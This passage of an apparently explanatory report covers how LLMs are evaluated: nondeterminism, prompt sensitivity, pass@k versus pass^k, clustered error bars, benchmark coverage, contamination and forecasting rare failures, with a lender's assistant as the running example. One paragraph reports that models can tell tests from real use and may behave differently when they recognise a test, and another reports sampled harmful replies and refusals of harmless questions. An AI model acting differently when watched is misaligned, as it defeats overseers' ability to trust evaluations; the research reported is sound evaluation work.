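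How often the problem occurs depends on the prompt and the machine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt in five batches. The text differed in only one of them, starting at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all with greedy decoding. Accuracy varied substantially when the model stored its numbers in a common 16-bit format and hardly at all with 32 bits. It varied more for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A likely reason is that a longer text has more places where two tokens are nearly tied.

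Developers can often fix the seed of the random number generator, which makes the random draws repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed does not remove differences caused by rounding and batching.

Conventional models round their numbers too, but the loan classifier makes one decision per borrower, and a change in the last digit matters only if the borrower is almost exactly at the cutoff. An LLM makes hundreds of decisions when it writes a letter, and each depends on the ones before it.

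### Wording and layout

Even a perfectly repeatable model would guarantee the lender the same letter only for identical prompts, and applicants don't all write the same thing. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much even trivial differences in prompts affected the accuracy of models of the time. They searched 320 prompt layouts, which differed in features such as separators, capitals and spacing, and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout on each of 53 tasks. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median gap was 17 percentage points and the largest was 88. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6 points and the largest was 56.

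Those models are several generations old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a model from a public ranking, since most benchmarks use only one wording.

*AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's invented creatures are. Mistral Large 4, a model from late 2026, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings of it. Each average comes from only ten responses, and the rewordings didn't all mean exactly the same thing (one said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet), so wording alone may not explain the whole difference. Responses to an open-ended creative task also probably vary more than answers to a factual question.

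Nobody seems to have found a general rule for which prompt changes matter. In the two model families that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares by size, smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of the prompt and larger ones to changes in the first half. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly finds no style of instruction that consistently makes different LLM judges agree more. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy across rewordings that keep the meaning, next to the usual score. A buyer could then see how much of a model's lead could come from the phrasing.

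### When better instructions make results worse

Developers often add general advice to a prompt in the hope of improving everything at once. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. There were three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from a supplied text with citations, and following instructions about things like length and layout. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check under four of the five prompts he tried. (The fifth added a short instruction to the minimal prompt and changed little.)

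| Model and task | Minimal prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt | Advice that respects the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

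The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and cut its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. The choice of cases is unlikely to explain that drop, because the 95% intervals (70% to 95% before, 17% to 48% after) don't overlap. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. The extraction gains look more impressive than they are, because with the minimal prompt the models often broke the required format by adding explanations or formatting around the data.

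The checks on cited answers looked for citation marks and expected terms, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that more answers were false. Commey also wrote the tasks, prompts and checks, ran each case once, and used models much weaker than the best models of 2026. The study shows that a plausible improvement can seriously harm one task while helping another, but not how often this happens. The lender therefore has reason to retest the refusal letters after rewriting an instruction, even if the change was only meant to improve the file summaries.

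### Right once or right every time

When answers vary, accuracy on a single try doesn't show whether a model will succeed at least once in several attempts or every time, and users differ in which they need. A programmer with good unit tests may be happy if one attempt in four works, because the tests will identify it. A lender that sends each applicant one letter needs all of the letters to be right.

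Two measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If a tester runs a prompt n times and c of the answers are correct, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a, and is zero if a is smaller than k.

The same results could support a claim of 100% or of 1%, depending on the measure. Suppose a model gets 5 of 6 tries at a prompt right. Pass@1, the probability that a single try is right, is 5/6, or 83%. Pass@4, the probability that at least one of four tries is right, is 100%, because only one of the six was wrong. Pass^4, the probability that all four are right, is 5/15, or 33%, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries from six avoid the wrong one. For four such prompts together, the probability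 that all 16 tries are right is (1/3)^4, about 1%.

(Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48% instead of 33%. That calculation treats 5/6 as the model's exact success rate, and over many sets of six tries it comes out too high on average.)

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to tasks that most people find easy. In one task, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

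The Google researchers started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by LLMs. They built a trial set of 500 prompts, sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new prompts for each. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Each prompt also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. This left 321 prompts. For each, they tried to write four variants that changed details such as names, order or layout but kept the logic. At least one model, out of what were now seven, also had to fail each variant. They managed this for 315 prompts, each of which formed a family of five with its variants.

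Four people then tried each original prompt, using pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator, search engine or AI. They got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous prompts or wrong reference answers. Finally they dropped one variant from each remaining family. The exam has 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, of which 316 include an image. On the originals that survived, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. (The filter itself raised that figure, since it removed the prompts on which people had done worst.)

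Eighteen models answered every prompt six times without tools, and an LLM judge compared their answers with the reference answers. The last two columns below show pass^4 for one prompt and for a whole family.

| Model | One try | All 4 tries on a prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
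| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
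| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If one success in 16 tries is enough, every model scores at least 98.5%, and the measure barely separates the best from the worst. If all 16 must succeed, Claude Opus 5.5 is 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, although it is only 6.6 points behind on a single try. Much of that widening is just arithmetic, as in the example of 5 right answers in 6. It still matters to anyone who has to rely on every answer. (Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall, because the exam counts refusing a harmless question as a failure.)

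On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, whereas a model that lacked an ability should have failed most of the prompts in a family. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. The researchers had checked that the four prompts shared the same logic, so prompts that people judge equivalent are evidently not always equivalent for an LLM.

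Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the top nine models still passed only 83% to 97% of families. More reasoning helped far more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

As Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, the exam can't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because it includes only prompts that some model had already failed. None of the 18 models tested was on the panel used to select the prompts, and 16 came out after the selection ended, which reduces the problem somewhat. But new models may share weaknesses with their predecessors, and the panel included three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. This imbalance could have made the exam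 slightly easier for OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. Several models scored higher on a single try than people, who got 90.8%, though people saw only the original prompts. Nobody tested how often a person would get all 16 tries right. People make slips too, so without that figure it's unclear whether the models are less reliable than people, or by how much.

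### Error bars for questions that come in groups

Four variants of one prompt provide less evidence than four unrelated prompts, because a model that fails one variant is somewhat more likely to fail the others. The formula for the loans is valid only when the cases are independent, so it gives too narrow an interval here. Kelly and colleagues therefore treated each family of variants as a unit when they computed their intervals.

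Suppose the lender asks its assistant ten questions about each of 100 loan files, and 80% of the answers are right. Treating these as 1,000 independent cases gives an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. But if the assistant either understands a file completely or gets everything about it wrong, there are really only 100 independent cases, and the interval is plus or minus 7.8 points. Real data usually fall somewhere in between. Miller gives a formula that covers the whole range:

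SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products in the sum are mostly positive, which increases the standard error.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which poses the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. Testers therefore have to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

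Repeated tries at one question also form a group. Asking 200 questions five times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases, so the tester should average the tries for each question before computing the error. Each additional try reduces the variance less than the one before. In the earlier example, where the chance of a right answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1, two tries per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the tester needs more questions.

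Ignoring all this can produce false rankings. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller recommends comparing models question by question on the same set, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In an example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by a third without requiring more data.

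### Seeing many outputs at once

These formulas need a score for every output. Someone still deciding what a good refusal letter looks like has to read some first, and how many they read affects what they conclude. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people writing prompts drew conclusions from single outputs. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

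Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use LLMs for open-ended tasks. The interviewees routinely looked at several outputs, often five to ten, but found long blocks of text overwhelming and had no agreed way to describe how much the outputs varied. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to look for unusual behaviour. Another pointed out that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different model.

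The team then built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as paths through one graph. The paths merge where outputs share words and split where they differ. A model asked repeatedly to invent a historical figure named most of the figures "Elara". Another prompt asked for a Greek god or goddess, and the model kept choosing Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, varying only the phrasing. Someone who saw only one of these answers could not have known how narrow the range was.

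In three experiments, paid online participants used both the graph and a plain list of the same outputs. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. They were more accurate with the list when answering detailed questions about one set of 20 outputs, such as which name appeared most often (by about 6 points), and when comparing the outputs of two prompts in detail (by 10 points). Most participants liked the idea of having both.

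The experiments compared two ways of showing many outputs, so they don't measure how much seeing many helps compared with seeing only one. The participants also played game designers working with short descriptions of monsters and places, and the graph became unreadable for long texts that diverged early. The lender's staff would probably have to read their letters as a list, and a list of 20 letters will usually not contain a fault that occurs in one letter in a thousand.

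## Why no set of tests covers every use

Running one prompt many times shows how much a model's answers to that prompt vary, but the lender's applicants will each write a different prompt. Unlike the loan classifier, the assistant accepts any text. An applicant can ask about interest rates, paste in a divorce settlement, complain in Tagalog or ask for help with a child's homework, and the assistant will produce some answer to each.

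### Counting the cases

Suppose the lender's staff expect the assistant to handle 50 tasks, 20 languages, 10 types of attached document and 5 groups of applicants whom it should serve equally well. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 combinations, without counting different wordings of the same question, and a test of 1,000 questions can include at most 2% of them. Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the answer. If an applicant has already made three requests, each for any of the 50 tasks, there are 125,000 possible histories, and the total rises to 6.25 billion combinations.

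The figure of 50 tasks is a guess. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) cites O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 task requirements for 923 occupations. These include only tasks that people do for pay.

The count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many of the combinations will never occur and many others will behave alike. More importantly, a tester doesn't have to try every case to estimate an average, just as a pollster doesn't have to ask every voter. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would give the assistant's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, however many kinds of conversation there are. The lender's 10,000 loans worked in the same way.

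But the sample has to come from real use, and a new product has none. An average can also hide poor results for small groups. If 2% of applicants write in Tagalog, a sample of 1,000 conversations will contain only about 20 of theirs. With a success rate of 80%, the confidence interval for that group is about plus or minus 18 points.

A sample also goes out of date, because people find new uses for a product once they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The measure counts everything a person has ever tried, however, so it could not fall. The people studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) began with a narrow set of uses and gradually turned to sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. A test the lender built from the first month's conversations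 would probably contain too few about such subjects.

Users are also giving models bigger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They estimate a nearly tenfold rise from the start of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

### What people ask for

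The largest studies of real use come from the companies that run the models. OpenAI uses an LLM to sort a million consumer ChatGPT requests a month by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files that the company released in October 2026. Some of the changes are large:

| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
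|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

This is an example of distribution shift. Suppose a model handles 95% of writing and programming requests well, and 70% of all other requests. It would succeed 81.9% of the time on the July 2024 mix of requests, but only 76.5% of the time on the September 2026 mix. An evaluator who still used the 2024 mix would overstate the model's success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

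OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that these figures exclude business accounts and Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Some of the fall in programming may be due to people moving to coding agents. Anthropic's March usage report (2026) found that coding had shifted from its chat product, Claude.ai, to the interface that developers use. Even so, computing tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap between 35% and 4.6% is wide enough to suggest that a test with the right mix of tasks for one product would not suit the other.

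No single use of Claude dominates. Anthropic's June report (2026) sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 types. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. The mix also changes from day to day. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

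Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent source, found a similar pattern in 3.4 million conversations that a panel of US adults had with ChatGPT between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, but it was the main subject of only 10.2% of conversations. When the researchers ran a separate classifier over every conversation and counted emotional support as health, the share rose to 22%. How much of a test should be about health therefore depends on how someone defines the categories.

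Some evidence suggests the list of uses is more manageable than this. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) used earlier Anthropic data on more than four million prompts, in which the 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all use. A tester could realistically cover those 100 tasks, but the rest of use is spread over thousands of rarer ones. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks that O*NET already lists, so its method can't show how often people do tasks O*NET doesn't list.

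### What benchmarks test instead

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They had an LLM match a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities in O*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the LLM about 90% of the time.

The benchmark examples were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could in principle attempt it, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%.

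Wang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the situations a system will face in use that its tests represent. They found that the 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work domains. This is probably an overestimate, since it equals 13 of O*NET's 23 broad job families, which suggests that a single example was enough to count a whole family as covered. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't increase coverage. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, covered 47.8% of domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop, which tests online shopping, covered 8.7% with 12,251.

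The researchers think much of the imbalance arises because benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and check. Unit tests can check a programmer's code, but nobody has an equivalent for a manager's decision to close a branch.

Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on what the benchmarks are for. Employment is a poor guide to what people currently ask of an LLM. A strong emphasis on programming is defensible for Claude, since computing accounts for 35% of its chat use, but it fits ChatGPT less well. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decision-making accounted for 21.6% of US work requests and computer tasks for 6.7%.

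The mismatch also appears within a single subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a climate benchmark, with about 6,100 that people had asked LLMs. Up to 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark concentrated on atmospheric science and almost ignored climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, but the difference in what the questions asked for remained even among those about atmospheric science.

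ClimaQA draws its questions from textbooks to test graduate-level science, so it is a little unfair to expect them to resemble the public's. But the difference is a reason not to treat a high ClimaQA score as evidence that a model gives good climate advice. Liu and colleagues also explain that benchmark builders don't simply use real questions because these are open-ended and depend on context, which makes reference answers hard to obtain.

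Miller and Tang tried to match benchmarks to six common uses of LLMs, including summarising, reviewing work and finding information. They searched the benchmarks that developers cite when releasing models, and found suitable ones for only four of the six uses.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the setting in which people use a model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that testers mostly send questions through the developers' interface, while ordinary users work in a chat window, often with web search on. Many benchmarks score one answer to one question, but in Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds.

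Questions from real users don't guarantee good coverage either. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes an automatic way to look for gaps, by recording which patterns of activity a benchmark's prompts trigger inside a model and matching those patterns to concepts. One set it examines comes from Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Step-by-step mathematical explanations were among the concepts this set covered best, while checking factual accuracy and refusing inappropriate requests were among those it covered worst.

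### Why success on one task doesn't carry over

Gaps in coverage matter partly because a model that does well on the tested tasks can't be relied on to do well on the rest. With people, success on some tasks often predicts success on others. An accountant who can consolidate the accounts of six companies can almost certainly add up a column of receipts, so an examiner doesn't test addition separately.

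Inferring a model's performance on one task from its performance on another is much less safe with LLMs than with conventional models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often treat programming and mathematics benchmarks as proxies for general reasoning, though many researchers dispute that they are. Humanity's First Exam showed that models that can do difficult work still fail some prompts that most people find easy. Similarly, Wang and colleagues analysed records of agents at work and found that they did best on self-contained activities and struggled to find information or coordinate with others, particularly in simpler tasks.

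Difficulty still matters. Wang and colleagues found that agents' success fell sharply as tasks required more steps, even in software engineering, where agents were strongest. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions people considered easy were generally easier for models too, but that no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to assume the model would make no mistakes. The lender therefore can't test a model only on the hardest loan questions and assume it will answer the easy ones correctly.

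Data contamination weakens the inference further, because a remembered answer is no evidence that the model could answer a similar question. Suppose a model would get 70% of a benchmark's 200 questions right if it had never seen any of them, but 60 of them were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is (140 × 0.70 + 60 × 0.95) / 200, or 77.5%. A tester could check for contamination by writing 200 new questions of the same difficulty, on which the model should score about 70%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two scores is about plus or minus 8.6 points, so the tester could easily attribute the 7.5-point gap to chance.

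Some benchmark builders try to prevent contamination with a canary, a random string of characters that they publish alongside the questions. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. CSET says nobody has established how well this works. The method depends on developers running the search, and it misses any copy of the questions posted without the string.

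A developer can also inflate a score without training on any of the test questions, by training on many similar ones. CSET calls this benchmark chasing and compares it to teaching to the test. The model may really become better at that kind of question, but it would be a mistake to assume that it has improved equally at everything else, because the developer chose the extra training to raise that score.

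### Checklists of behaviour

Software engineers also work on programs with too many possible inputs to try, so they often test one behaviour at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that applied this idea to the language models of the time.

The tester draws up a grid with a row for each capability, such as understanding negation, and a column for each type of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. For example, a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label "The food was not good" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction, such as adding a complaint to a review. The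 tester then turns each idea into hundreds of cases by using templates with blanks for nouns and adjectives.

A team using CheckList found new bugs in a commercial review classifier that it had already tested extensively. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

The method suits LLMs in that invariance tests don't need a reference answer. The lender can change an applicant's name and check that the assistant still quotes the same interest rate. When the output is a whole letter, someone still has to decide whether two differently worded versions mean the same thing. The grid is harder to draw up for an LLM than for a review classifier, which does one job, so a few people can think of most of the capabilities it needs. An assistant with 50 tasks needs 50 such lists, and each will omit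 whatever its writers didn't think of.

### Generated test cases

An LLM can write test cases far faster than people. *OccuBench* (2026) uses LLM-written cases to test agents in 100 professional scenarios from 65 specialised fields, including nuclear safety and emergency coordination. Few people could build working copies of such workplaces, so a language model simulates them by producing the responses that the agent's tools would return.

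The result is much broader than most benchmarks, but only 382 tasks remained after filtering, fewer than four per scenario. The filter removed tasks that the agents always or never solved, and the builders then kept the difficulty level with the lowest success rate. This selection helps separate strong agents from weak ones, but a score of 60% doesn't imply that an agent would succeed at 60% of such work. Someone who knows nuclear safety would also have to check that the simulated plant behaves like a real one.

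Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work, while tasks written by people tended to involve more fields and skills. Generated cases can also resemble one another, so a large set may contain little variety. A model that names most of its invented historical figures "Elara" may well generate a thousand loan applicants with much the same problems. The lender could reduce this repetition by specifying the language, document and type of applicant for each case, but it would then be choosing from its own list again.

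### Testing for one use

Another response is to build each evaluation around a particular use. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose this in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, where they argue that it is nearly impossible to say which of two models is better without knowing the task.

If the lender's assistant only has to handle 12 tasks in 2 languages, with 4 types of document and 3 groups of applicants, there are 288 combinations to test. Ten cases for each would make 2,880, which a small team could assemble and partly read. The lender's staff, unlike the model's builder, also know what a good answer looks like.

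According to CSET, many such tests are ad hoc, and amount to someone trying a few emails before deciding whether to keep using the model. People can also type anything, even into an assistant built for a narrow purpose. The assistant will still receive the homework question and, eventually, a message from someone who has lost their job and is in despair. The lender can instruct the model to decline anything that isn't about loans, but then it has to test whether the model follows that instruction, and the inputs for that test could again be any text.

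The use may also expand without the lender noticing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. A loan officer might start asking the assistant to interpret contracts, which none of the 2,880 cases would cover.

### Predicting results on untested tasks

If testers can't try every task, they might predict the results from the ones they have tried. The most developed attempt is ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It works like this:

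1. An LLM rates each test question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level. The scales include how much reasoning the question demands, how much specialist knowledge, and how unusual it is.
2. The researchers run a model on thousands of rated questions and see how its success falls as the demands rise. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.
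3. A separate program learns from these results to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, given only the question's ratings.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in reasoning with numbers and 3 in professional knowledge, and a lender wants to know whether it can explain what happens to a joint mortgage when one borrower dies. If that question requires a 2 in reasoning with numbers and a 4 in professional knowledge, the model will probably fail because it has too little professional knowledge. An ordinary benchmark average combines the two abilities, so the lender could not identify this weakness from it.

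The predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024. As with the loan classifier's accuracy, that figure is less impressive if always making the same prediction would do nearly as well. But predictions based on the scales were better than those made directly from the text of the questions, especially on benchmarks that the program hadn't seen.

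ADeLe estimates ability from benchmark results, so contamination that inflates a score will also inflate the estimate. It also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, which excludes most refusal letters. Its 18 scales can't capture every reason for failure. ADeLe would probably give similar ratings to all four variants of a prompt in Humanity's First Exam, and so predict similar results, although models often failed only one.

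The lender could still use such predictions to decide what to test first. It might run many tests on cases where the model seems about equally likely to succeed or fail, and only a few where it seems very likely to succeed. It would need those few because otherwise nobody would notice if the predictions of success were wrong.

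## Rare failures and the cost of finding them

Suppose the lender tests its assistant on 3,000 questions and every answer is acceptable. The formula used for the loans doesn't work in this case. With an accuracy of 100%, the standard deviation is √(1 × 0) = 0, so the confidence interval has zero width, which would wrongly imply that the assistant can never fail.

### The rule of three

A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each answer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n answers succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

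(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

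A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a system has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3 million, three times better than the target of 1 in a million, has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule treats the tests as random draws from the cases the system will meet in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines reliability relative to a particular pattern of use. If none of the lender's 3,000 questions came from self-employed applicants, the absence of failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate for those applicants. The paper excludes agents and long conversations because memory or tools can make each task depend on earlier ones, in which case the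 tests are not independent.

Other departures from the assumptions loosen the bound or invalidate it. If the 3,000 questions are 30 questions about each of 100 loan files, and failures depend mostly on the file, the bound is closer to 3/100 than to 3/3,000. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the developers rewrite the prompt after each failure and rerun the same questions until all pass, the rule doesn't apply, because they have fitted the prompt to the test.

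*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents by having a second program play the customer. Seven people read and listened to 50 of the simulated conversations and found no fault with the customer. By the rule of three, the simulated customer's failure rate should be below 6%. Yet when the researchers ran the benchmark on four systems, they had to regenerate 12.0% of the trials, almost always because the simulated customer had strayed from its instructions. At a 12% failure rate, 50 clean conversations in a row would happen about once in 600 attempts. The two samples probably differed. The 50 conversations all came from the airline scenarios, while the benchmark also covers two other fields, and the automatic checks may have been stricter than the reviewers.

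Tests can also differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves in real use.

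Even with the right prompts, a tester who tries each one only once can miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

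Wording greatly affected these probabilities. Qwen 2.5 7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and a 45% chance with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A tester who had bounded the risk for the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk for that rewording.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge the gap by extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works like this:

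1. For each test prompt, the tester estimates the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1%, so a prompt that has never produced the behaviour still provides information.
2. The tester converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest.
3. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for things like record floods, suggests that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The tester fits that line to the ten scores.
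4. The tester extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

If these scores lie on a straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−6, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Shrinking it by another quarter each time gives 4.5 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The riskiest of a million prompts would produce the behaviour about 0.3% of the time, even though the tester would probably never have seen the behaviour.

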